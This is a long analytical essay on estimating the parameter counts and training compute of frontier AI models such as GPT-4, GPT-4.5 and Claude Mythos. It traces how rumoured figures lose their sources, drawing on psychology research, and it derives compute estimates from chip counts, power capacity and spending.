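| 100 days | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Both methods give results close to the leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, but their agreement is probably weak evidence that the total is right. To reach exactly that total, the cluster would have needed 35.4% utilisation over 90 days or 31.9% over 100, which almost exactly match the two ends of the leaked utilisation range. Whoever compiled the figures probably calculated utilisation by dividing the operation count by the cluster's peak output, in which case the hardware count was bound to agree.

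The remaining test, which DeepSeek-V3 passed earlier, is whether the implied utilisation is believable. It is, because it falls within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives for large runs. But with the leaked figures for tokens, chips and duration, any active size from about 230 billion to 430 billion parameters would pass. Someone who knew the two formulas could also have invented figures that passed.

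The best-known number in the leak gets no support from this arithmetic at all, because neither formula contains total parameters.

The expert figures can be used to check the leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each make 1.776 trillion. Two active experts make 222 billion, so the layers that all the experts share would need about 58 billion to bring the active parameters to 280 billion. Adding that 58 billion to the 16 experts gives 1.83 trillion, which rounds to the leaked total. The description is therefore consistent in some detail, which casual guesses often aren't, but all of it comes from one account.

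The cost provides a weak outside check on the leak. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours, so $63 million implies a price of roughly $1.05 to $1.17 an hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. His figure doesn't refute the leak, because the same chip-hours at $2 each would cost $108 million to $120 million, and he may also have included work outside the final run.

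### Which of the GPT-4 sources were independent?

Semafor, Hotz, SemiAnalysis and, later, Nvidia seem to support an estimate of one to two trillion parameters for GPT-4. These four sources (counting Chintala as part of Hotz's claim) are less independent than they look.

Semafor's figure probably came from a different source than the others, since someone who knew the total was 1.8 trillion would be unlikely to round it to 1 trillion. The source may have had a vaguer version of the same information, such as "over a trillion", or may have been wrong. Either way, Semafor's figure supports only the order of magnitude.

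Hotz and SemiAnalysis give similar totals, 1.76 and 1.8 trillion parameters, but Hotz described eight experts of 220 billion each and SemiAnalysis described 16 of 111 billion. The two descriptions are consistent if Hotz's 220 billion was the combined size of the two experts that process each token, since 16 experts make eight such pairs. His unexplained "16 inferences" may have begun as a mention of the 16 experts and changed over several retellings. If this guess is right, Hotz had a garbled version of the description that SemiAnalysis later published in full.

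Patel and Wong refer to a January 2023 SemiAnalysis article that outlined GPT-4's architecture before the model's release, so their account did not simply build on Hotz's. They had a reason to be careful, because they had a reputation to protect among subscribers who work in the chip industry, but they also made money by selling detailed secrets.

Some of the leaked numbers were circulating before the leak. Soon after GPT-4 came out, commenters on an internet forum estimated its training compute at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by assuming 25,000 A100s, 90 days and 50% utilisation. They had taken the chip count from an investment bank's note. SemiAnalysis may have had its own source for the same chip count, but the number was already public when SemiAnalysis reported it in July. Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4 doesn't provide independent confirmation, because it also rests on secondhand reports.

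### Nvidia's 1.8-trillion-parameter model

Nvidia is the most interesting of the later sources because, as a supplier, it has access to its customers. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's engineers have good reason to learn the size and structure of their largest customers' models when they design new chips.

In March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, introduced the company's new Blackwell chips at its annual conference. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reports him as saying that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and needed several trillion training tokens. The article paraphrases him, so the reporter may have added the name GPT-4. Nvidia's slides called the model "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture-of-experts). Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) was rightly cautious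 in its headline, but suggested that the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan might have confirmed the link.

Nvidia does not identify the model in its written material. *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE model with 16 experts" to explain how to spread a large model over 64 chips. In a 4-bit format, the model's parameters take up 900 gigabytes, so they need at least five chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia also used GPT-MoE-1.8T to advertise how much faster its new systems train. Both exercises need only the model's dimensions, so a company can run them on a mock-up filled with random numbers.

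The figure of 16 experts matches SemiAnalysis's account rather than Hotz's. Nvidia may have known GPT-4's design from working with OpenAI and Microsoft, which would make it a good second source. Or its engineers may have wanted a realistic large model for their charts and picked the one that had circulated widely online for eight months, which would also have avoided revealing a customer's secret. Nvidia was comparing chips, and the comparison would have been just as valid if GPT-4 were half that size.

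Huang did give one figure that is about 40% above the leaked one, which might suggest that he had information from another source. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports his figure, that training such a model takes 30 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This matches his remark, reported by AIwire, that a single chip would need a thousand years. A chip running at a quadrillion operations per second would do 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

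Huang seems to have multiplied by GPT-4's total size, as though the model were dense. With all 1.8 trillion parameters active, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require 2.8 trillion tokens. With 280 billion active, it would require 18 trillion, which few people would call "several trillion". If Huang did use the total size, his compute figure came close to the leak because two errors cancelled, and it is not independent evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

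### The two-trillion-parameter model of 2026

Two years later, a similar slide started a new argument. In his keynote on 16 March 2026 (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026), Huang showed a 2-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE" with context windows of 128,000 and 400,000 tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once.

Huang was again promoting Nvidia's chips in his 2026 keynote. *GTC 2026 Keynote* (jazracherif, 2026) describes how he divided models into price tiers and plotted how much text each generation of hardware could produce per megawatt against how fast each user would receive it. He wanted executives to remember his claims about the hardware, such as that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would improve the "premium" tier tenfold.

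In April two forum commenters disagreed about what the slides implied about GPT-5's size. One had estimated from the memory of the servers available to OpenAI that GPT-5 had between 300 billion and 900 billion total parameters. The other objected that the two context windows on the slides exactly matched those of the GPT-5 series, the shorter one in ChatGPT and the longer one for developers. He took this as fairly strong evidence that GPT-5 had about 2 trillion parameters.

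The first commenter replied that the slides were probably a holdover from GPT-4. He thought Nvidia might have that model's weights, or at least a mock-up of the same shape for designing hardware. He added that about 2 trillion parameters suited the compute OpenAI had in 2022, and that later models could have shrunk because developers had learned to get more out of a given size. His opponent pointed out that Huang's earlier model had 1.8 trillion parameters, so the 2026 figure could not have been carried over from it.

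That last objection is weak, because Nvidia could have rounded 1.8 up to 2 for a new presentation. The match with GPT-5's context windows is better evidence. A window of 128,000 tokens is common, but 400,000 is unusual enough that Nvidia may well have had GPT-5 in mind. But a chipmaker needs a typical workload for a realistic demonstration, and it can combine GPT-5's context lengths with any large model. The slides make it somewhat more likely that GPT-5 has 2 trillion parameters, but they are far from establishing it.

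There is no obvious way to prove either reading wrong. If OpenAI revealed that GPT-5 had 600 billion parameters, Nvidia would not have to correct anything, since it did not put OpenAI's name on the model. A generic label deserves less weight than one that names the customer, because the supplier avoids the risk of being contradicted.

### Elon Musk on the size of Claude

On 9 April 2026, Musk posted that Grok was half the size of Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. Converting these ratios into parameter counts requires a size for Grok. The natural choice is the 0.5 trillion parameters he had given for Grok 4.20 in February, which makes Sonnet 1 trillion and Opus 5 trillion. The commenter who argued for a larger GPT-5 had already made this conversion when he wrote that Musk had estimated the two Claude models at about 1 trillion and 5 trillion.

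The result depends on which Grok model is used for the conversion. Musk had earlier said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, and applying the same ratio to that model would give Opus 30 trillion. The ratios are also round numbers. If "a tenth" means anything from 8% to 12%, Opus has between 4.2 and 6.3 trillion parameters, and if "half" means 40% to 60%, Sonnet has between 0.8 and 1.3 trillion. Anthropic has released several models under each name, and they may not all be the same size.

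Musk's companies had become closely tied to Anthropic by the summer, but mostly after his post, so those ties don't clearly explain how he could have known the size of its models. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's agreement to rent computing capacity from SpaceX became public in May, less than three months after Musk had called Anthropic "evil". The programmer Simon Willison quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which says that the capacity was to build up during May and June. Musk may have been negotiating with Anthropic in early April, and a supplier might learn what hardware a customer wants. That could support a good guess at the size of the customer's models, but the customer would not need to disclose it.

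Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that some xAI employees were using Claude for coding instead of Grok. Any paying customer can see a model's price, speed and quality, all of which outsiders use to infer its size. Former Anthropic employees or shared suppliers could have told Musk more. Without knowing which of these sources he relied on, one can't tell whether he was repeating inside information or making his own estimate.

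It is much clearer how Musk benefits from the comparison. If Opus is ten times as large as Grok, Grok's weaker results look good for a small model, and xAI can expect to catch up by building bigger ones. At the time, xAI was training models of up to 10 trillion parameters. Three months later, Musk used similar reasoning to promote Grok 4.5, which Axios quoted him as calling "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". An inflated figure for Opus's size would make both claims more persuasive.

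Musk does sometimes praise competitors. Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) quotes him as saying in July that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", which he called the leader in AI. Because this admission went against his interests, it is more believable than a comparison that flatters his own product. But it concerned the quality of Anthropic's models, and he could still be guessing about their size.

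Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to the ratios. Its silence is weak support for Musk, even though the company does correct some mistakes, as it did with Mollick's blog post. It could correct Mollick's figure without revealing any model's size, but saying that Opus was much smaller than 5 trillion parameters would have given competitors part of the information it withholds.

Musk's claim can be refuted, unlike Nvidia's reference to an unnamed model, because it names two model families and implies a parameter count for each. It doesn't cover Claude Mythos, for which a separate figure of 10 trillion circulates. The EU's AI Act entitles companies that build products on Anthropic's newer models to those models' parameter counts, so some people outside Anthropic may already be able to check Musk's claim.

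## How a claim loses its source

Anthropic has never published a parameter count for Claude Mythos, but many websites say it has 10 trillion parameters. Some cite Anthropic, and others cite a leaked Anthropic document. The reporter who broke news of the leak quoted only a comparison with older models.

That report appeared on 26 March 2026. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft blog post that Anthropic had left by mistake in a publicly searchable data store. The draft introduced a new tier of models called Capybara, "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". It also used the name "Claude Mythos", with no version number, apparently for the same model. Beyond the comparison with Opus, Nolan reported nothing about the model's size except a remark that it was expensive to run. She is unlikely to have left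 out a parameter count, since the big developers so rarely reveal one.

The earliest dated mention of the 10 trillion figure came two days later, on 28 March, when AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) summarised an article on the gadget site Geeky Gadgets about a "Claude Mythos 5" of that size. AInauten rightly doubted the number, warning that no announcement or technical paper supported it and that the story looked like clickbait. But it also dismissed the model itself, writing that Anthropic had made no public statement about any such model, when a spokesperson had already confirmed the new model to Fortune.

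By 29 March the number was being reported as part of the leak. Smith's *Leaked Details Reveal Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos 5' as 10-Trillion Parameter Model*, a page marked as AI-generated, described the exposed data as "revealing a massive 10-trillion parameter architecture". Its only listed source was a YouTube video by a channel called WorldofAI. The claim traces back no further than a gadget site and this video channel, and it isn't clear which of them had the number first or where either got it.

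### From leaked to "publicly acknowledged"

Some writers treated Anthropic's confirmation that the model existed as confirmation of the 10-trillion-parameter figure too. PixelMind AI's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, which cites Fortune as its source, describes "a 10-trillion-parameter model that the company calls a 'step change'". The spokesperson did say "a step change", but the parameter count did not come from Anthropic. Another PixelMind AI article called Mythos 5 "the first publicly acknowledged 10-trillion-parameter AI model", which reads as though Anthropic had acknowledged the model's size as well as its existence.

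Other pages made similar changes. AlgeriaTech's *A New Scaling Tier for Frontier Models* says that on 26 March Anthropic confirmed "Claude Mythos 5", a name the company had not yet used. AI Prompt Packs' *Claude Mythos 5* says Anthropic had "officially launched" it. The website bra-khet gives the scale as "an estimated" 10 trillion but, in the same sentence, calls Mythos the first model "to definitively cross that threshold". Patiño's *Claude Mythos 5* moves the date of the leak to the end of April.

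These pages are worthless as evidence about Mythos, but the number also reached a national newspaper. The Indian Express article *Too powerful to release?* quoted the commentator Nina Schick: "Ten trillion parameters: the first model in this weight class." The newspaper introduced her as an AI expert, wrote that she "noted" the figures, and added no caveat. Readers have a named person to trust but no indication of where she got the number.

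Estimates of the number of active parameters and the training cost circulated alongside the 10 trillion figure. AI Magicx's *Claude Mythos 5* puts the active parameters at 800 billion to 1.2 trillion and credits unnamed "independent researchers". PixelMind AI and Patiño give the same range without attribution. PixelMind AI estimates that training cost $5 billion to $15 billion, and Schick gives $10 billion, the midpoint of that range.

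At the middle values used earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($2.50 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation), the claimed $10 billion would buy about 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is enough to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 950 trillion tokens, 64 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 had. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so they would raise the token count further. The $10 billion could be right only if it covers a great deal besides the final run, and neither Schick nor PixelMind AI mentions any other spending.

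### Reviews of a model that did not exist yet

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The next day, Paramkusham (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 Review*, presented a review of a 10-trillion-parameter Mythos 5. On 9 April, Pragmatic Techie (2026), in *The Trillion-Parameter Bloat*, said that Anthropic had launched this model, and cited Geeky Gadgets. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June, the date of Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic sets AI performance records with new Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

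The most elaborate version is AI Magicx's guide for developers, with prices dated April 2026. It includes a model identifier to paste into code, a price of $30 per million input tokens, response times, benchmark scores to a tenth of a percentage point and an account of head-to-head tests against GPT-5.4. It also lists the model as available to ordinary Claude subscribers, at about 20 messages a day. Nobody could have bought the product it describes, and when the real Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens. The guide also wrongly puts 10 trillion above "the number of synapses in the human brain", which is at least ten times larger.

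Whoever first wrote "Mythos 5" was probably guessing. Anthropic's best public model in March was Claude Opus 4.6, so 5 was the natural next number. The guess was correct, which makes the early pages harder to recognise as invented. Someone who looks up the size of Mythos 5 today will find reviews and developer guides that use the right name, and has to check their dates to see that they were published before the model was released.

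### Ten trillion for everyone

In August 2026, the figure of 10 trillion parameters was also attached to OpenAI's next model. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI outlet 新智元 republished by 凤凰网, is inconsistent about whether the figure is confirmed. The headline presents it as a rumour, but the first line states "GPT-6, with 10 trillion parameters" as a fact. A few paragraphs later, the article says that if Astra, the model's other name, really has 10 trillion, it is over five times the size of GPT-4. Further down, it drops the "if" and expresses amazement that GPT-6 has reached 10 trillion. The comparison also relies on the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, so both numbers in it are rumours.

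The article credits an X account called ChrisGPT with the news that GPT-6 would come out in August, but attributes the model's size only to "several people" who had leaked details in July. According to the article, they put its scale at "about 10T", compared with "about 4T tokens" for an earlier model called Spud. It is therefore unclear whether the T's counted parameters or tokens. Four trillion training tokens would be very few for a leading model of 2026, less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's, so somebody probably wrote "tokens" instead of "parameters". The financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried the article the same morning as *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, adding a summary at the top that states the 10 trillion figure without a hedge.

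Two weeks later, *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* (2026) attached the number to another model, Bel. It repeated a claim by the X user Leo (@synthwavedd) that OpenAI had finished pretraining Bel, with over 10 trillion total parameters, for use after GPT-6. Leo said the base for GPT-6 was a different model, Doug, whereas 新智元's article described Doug as "not GPT-6". Leo also described Bel as similar in size to GPT-4.5, which would put GPT-4.5 near 10 trillion parameters too and mean that Mythos was not the first model of that size.

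Mythos has no such claim in any case. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* notes that Alibaba's research academy built a 10-trillion-parameter model, M6, on 512 chips in November 2021. M6 was an early, extremely sparse design that today's small open models outperform, but it did have 10 trillion parameters.

| Model | Who gave the figure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | Alibaba | November 2021 | Finished research model |
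| Claude "Mythos 5" | Nobody identifiable | March 2026 | Rumour |
| Unnamed xAI model | Elon Musk | April 2026 | Stated, for a model still in training |
| GPT-6 | "Several people" | July–August 2026 | Rumour |
| ByteDance model | Financial Times sources | August 2026 | Reported as an upper limit, model still in training |
| Bel | Leo, an X user | August 2026 | Reported as "over" 10 trillion |

Musk's figure is the only one in the table from 2026 that a developer has stated about its own model. The ByteDance figure at least comes from news reporting. Palyekar reports in *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* that the Financial Times got it from people with knowledge of the matter, though Reuters could not verify it.

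The same Financial Times report gave lower sizes for Anthropic's models. It cited "industry estimates" of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5, the version Anthropic sells to everyone. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* said that these figures were unconfirmed, but later used "the roughly 5 trillion-parameter range associated with Fable" as a size class for Chinese models.

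The two estimates can't both be right. Anthropic's system card introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June as two configurations of one new model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls their successors "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the next pair as the same underlying model. A difference in safeguards can't account for a gap of 3 trillion parameters. Whoever supplied the estimates seems to have assumed that the restricted model was bigger, which makes the 8 trillion doubtful too.

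Four days after the Financial Times report, 钛媒体 (TMTPost) repeated the 8 trillion estimate in an article on M6 and GPT-6, which said that companies compete on parameter counts partly because they are the hardest figure to fake. The article wrongly attributes the model to OpenAI, saying in translation that "even OpenAI's Mythos 5" is estimated at only 8 trillion, but three paragraphs later it calls the model Claude Mythos 5. It first describes the 10 trillion figure for GPT-6 as a rumour, then says OpenAI has "thrown out" the number to announce that it leads the field, though OpenAI had made no such announcement. Near the end, it says Astra has not yet reached 10 trillion parameters, although 新智元 had treated Astra and GPT-6 as one model the day before.

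钛媒体's arithmetic is better than its attributions. It assumed 1 trillion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, calculated 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and priced the chips for such a run at $100 million to $200 million. The lowest cost PixelMind AI gave for a model of the same total size is at least 25 times higher.

Mythos could still have about 10 trillion parameters. If Musk's figure of 5 trillion for Opus were right, a larger tier would have more than that, and some outsiders have calculated their own estimates of nearly 10 trillion from hardware. But the 10 trillion figure was circulating within two days of the leak, so anyone who made an estimate later probably knew what answer others expected.

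### Three older numbers

A well-known false figure for GPT-4's size came from Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras. In August 2021 Wired quoted him as saying: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would take several years. Cerebras was then presenting a chip cluster meant for models of up to 120 trillion parameters, so the forecast suited his product. Within weeks Sam Altman told an online meetup that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, according to attendees' notes.

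The claim kept spreading despite the denial. Late in 2022, a chart circulated on social media that showed GPT-3 as a small dot of 175 billion parameters and GPT-4 as an enormous circle of 100 trillion. The chart omitted that the figure for GPT-4 came from Feldman at Cerebras, who had based it on conversations with OpenAI. When an interviewer asked Altman about the chart in January 2023, he called it "complete bullshit". If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is right, the chart overstated GPT-4's size by a factor of about 56.

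The second case began in October 2023, when a group at Microsoft posted a paper on CodeFusion, a small model for writing code, with a table that listed ChatGPT's size as 20 billion parameters. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran its models, so many readers took the entry for an accidental disclosure. The group then withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a Forbes article without citing it and had no direct knowledge of ChatGPT's size. The withdrawal does little to distinguish a leak from an unsourced guess, because a company would withdraw a paper for either reason. Some readers nevertheless saw it as proof that the number was real.

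The third case is MEDEC, a test of whether language models can find mistakes in clinical notes, which researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington published in December 2024. Their paper listed approximate sizes for the models they tested, including 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, 300 billion for o1-preview and 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers did say that most of these figures were estimates from public articles, but posts and news stories presented the list as Microsoft revealing its partner OpenAI's numbers.

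The list of model sizes in the Microsoft paper should have made readers doubt that the figures were inside information. Microsoft had no special access to Claude at the time, and the 175 billion parameters listed for Sonnet is also the published size of GPT-3. The 1.76 trillion listed for GPT-4 is the total The Decoder calculated from a remark George Hotz made on a podcast. The figure went from news sites into the paper's table, and was then repeated as inside information from Microsoft.

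### Why the number outlasts its source

Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from "source monitoring". In a 1993 review, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people infer a memory's origin afterwards, from how vivid the memory is, what else comes to mind with it and what seems plausible, rather than reading it from a label stored with the memory. Someone can therefore remember a thing accurately but be wrong about where it came from.

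A 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss shows how this affects belief. Students read identical articles credited to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda. Immediately afterwards, the articles credited to trustworthy sources had shifted opinion about three times as much as the others. Four weeks later, that advantage was gone. Students given a trustworthy source had drifted back toward their earlier opinions, while those given an untrustworthy one had moved toward the article's position. In a follow-up two years later, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants who the speaker had been, and the difference returned. So the students still remembered the source to some extent but had stopped connecting it with the claim.

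People can also mistake familiarity for knowledge. Larry Jacoby and colleagues (1989) had people read a list of invented names and then judge which names in a longer list belonged to famous people. Right after reading, participants could reject the invented names because they remembered the list. A day later, they mistook those names for famous ones more often than they did invented names they had never seen. Someone who has repeatedly seen the figure "10 trillion" may likewise mistake it for something they know, though nobody seems to have tested this with parameter counts.

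People misreport sources even when they have them in front of them, so memory is only part of the explanation. Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge (2015) pooled 28 studies that checked statements in medical articles against the works they cited. Of the 7,321 statements, about 25% misrepresented the source, and about 12% did so seriously. Their larger update ten years later put the overall rate at about 17%, with roughly half of the errors serious.

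Those are rates for one step, in journals with editors and reviewers. If each retelling had an independent 17% chance of introducing an error, only about 40% of claims would remain accurate after five retellings. Serious errors alone, at 8% per retelling, would affect about a third. The problem is worse than this rough illustration suggests, because once one writer drops "estimated", later writers who copy from him never see the word and can't restore it.

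Repeated errors can reveal this kind of copying. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury (2003) examined some 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper and found misprints in 196 of them, but only 45 distinct misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. People who look up a paper themselves make their own mistakes, so the repeats must come from copying other reference lists. Dividing 45 by 196 gives 23%, a rough estimate of the share of citing authors who had consulted the original. The premature name "Mythos 5" and the range of 800 billion to 1.2 trillion active parameters can be used in the same way. If a page from April 2026 contains both, its writer almost certainly copied them from another page, so a dozen such pages may amount to one source.

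Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one medical belief, about the role of a protein in a muscle disease, through 242 papers and 675 citations. Papers that supported the belief received 94% of the citations to primary data, and those that contradicted it received 6%. He also found hypotheses that came to be accepted as fact because later papers cited them as fact, without any new experiments, which he called transmutation. "Publicly acknowledged" is a fair example from outside medicine, though it took weeks rather than the years his cases took.

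### An attribution repaired

In a 2026 forum discussion, a claim began to lose its source, but the attribution was, unusually, corrected. One commenter credited another, who estimates model sizes from chip memory, with forecasting that a 2028 model would have 240 trillion parameters and would therefore handle tasks eight times as long as the trend implied. The second commenter replied that the eightfold part was "your claim, not mine".

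The commenter thanked him, corrected the text and explained how he had reached the eight. His explanation included the line "IIRC Claude Opus and Mythos Preview had 2T and 10T parameters" (IIRC means "if I recall correctly"). A third reader asked how reliable the two numbers were. The estimator answered that he had no idea where the 2 trillion came from and that he had expected 3 trillion for Opus 4. The commenter then thought of a possible source. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had once estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was equivalent to a dense model of 2 trillion parameters, and the commenter had confused that model with Opus. He had attributed an OpenAI number to an Anthropic model, the reverse of 钛媒体's mistake.

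Even that explanation may be incomplete. The guide by AI Magicx had printed the same pair of figures in April, "est. ~2T" for Opus 4.6 and 10 trillion for Mythos 5. The commenter may never have seen it, or may have seen it and forgotten. Without notes, he was reconstructing the source from what seemed plausible.

The correction worked because the person misquoted was there to object, and because "IIRC" was still attached to the numbers when someone asked. *Claude Mythos 5*, an article for small businesses, had neither advantage, but it still attributes the 10 trillion figure to "post-leak speculation in secondary coverage". A hurried reader, though, will remember the heading directly below that sentence, which is about whether such businesses need "a 10T-parameter model".

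Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* handled a guess about Mythos better. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had guessed that its training compute was around 10²⁷ FLOP, and the article quotes his full sentence, including the words "I speculate" and his reason, Anthropic's overall supply of compute. It adds that the figure is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict, and that it found no reliable estimates for recent models. Greenblatt's number could still be wrong by a large factor, but anyone who learns more about how many chips Anthropic had can correct it.

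## Counting chips, power and money

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling equipment. A data centre is harder to hide than a parameter count, so outsiders study satellite images of the sites, read permits, add up chip sales and compare spending figures from filings and news reports. They then estimate training compute with the hardware count, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and training time. This evidence is fairly good for estimating how much hardware a company had, but much worse for estimating how much of it trained one model.

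### From megawatts to chips

Cooling equipment in satellite images helps indicate how much power a site can use, because the site has to remove the heat its chips produce from electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the organisation estimates a site's power capacity from its chillers, along with permits and hardware specifications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check, since permits and company publications aren't reliable enough on their own.

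OpenAI has stated the total power capacity of the data centres it uses, so outsiders can skip this step for its fleet as a whole. The figures are 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn them into chips:

1. Settle what the power figure covers. "IT power" is what the servers and network can draw. Power for the whole facility, including cooling, is 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power.
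2. Divide by the power each chip needs. An H100 with its share of the server draws 1,275 watts, and other IT equipment adds about 14%, so a megawatt runs roughly 690 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts, so a megawatt runs roughly 480.
3. Estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI reportedly rents its chips on long contracts and keeps them for years, so each year's additions should resemble what Nvidia sold between six weeks and six months earlier.
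4. Convert everything to H100 equivalents, by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. A GB200 counts as 2.53.

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could have powered either 1.3 million H100s or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Assuming a mix of chips based on Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

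Outsiders can also estimate a company's computing capacity from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of that year by the going price per chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, very close to the result from power. For the end of 2024 the two estimates are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power figure more, because a year's total spending doesn't show how fast the company was spending in December.

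Chip sales can give an upper limit on the whole industry's compute, but a chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

Estimators can sometimes calculate a model's training compute directly from what it cost to train. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* divided Mistral Large's known training cost by the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider, and got 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels low-precision.

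### The GPT-4.5 cluster

Epoch AI used the hardware route for GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the chips and the length of the run than about the number of operations. For each input, it chose a low value that it thought had a 10% chance of being too high and a high value that it thought had a 10% chance of being too low.

| Input | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | Inferred from satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another analyst's estimate |
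| Training duration | 90 days | 165 days | Inferred; the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | Inferred from a typical market price of about $2 |

Epoch AI wanted a cost, so it did not need to convert these inputs into operations. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the two ends come to:

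40,000 chips for 90 days ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 chips for 165 days ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

These two results make the estimate look less certain than it is. If the number of chips and the duration are independent, the chance that both fall below their low values is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The total could also be below 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with, for example, very few chips and an ordinary duration. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the overall chance of a total that low is about 4%. The range that leaves out 10% at each end is then narrower, from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 2.6 × 10²⁶.

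However, the inputs may not be independent. A developer planning a run of a given size needs more days if it has fewer chips, which would make low values for both even rarer. Uncertainty about utilisation, by contrast, widens the range somewhat.

The cluster estimate favours the literal reading of OpenAI's ambiguous remark about "another 10x jump". That reading implies ten times GPT-4's operations, about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well inside the estimated range. The effective-compute reading implies 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below even the product of the two low values.

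However, the timeline in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, shows only one building running at the site in mid-2024, with the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s. A second building of the same size opened in January 2025. If GPT-4.5 trained only at Goodyear between May and September, it used fewer chips than the low end of Epoch AI's range, and its total training compute would be 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

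The most likely explanation is that OpenAI also used other sites, since its chief system architect said that the run needed more than one cluster. If so, images of one site can't establish the size of the whole run. The opening dates are also approximate, because Epoch AI interpolated them between satellite images.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called GPT-6 Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". GPT-4.5 must therefore have used 100,000 or fewer, and Epoch AI's high estimate for it was 100,000.

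### Three hundred megawatts for Claude Mythos

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who works out feasible model sizes from each year's available hardware, estimates the compute used to train Anthropic's largest model. Nesov starts from the power a leading AI company had in late 2025 and assumes that one pretraining run used part of it.

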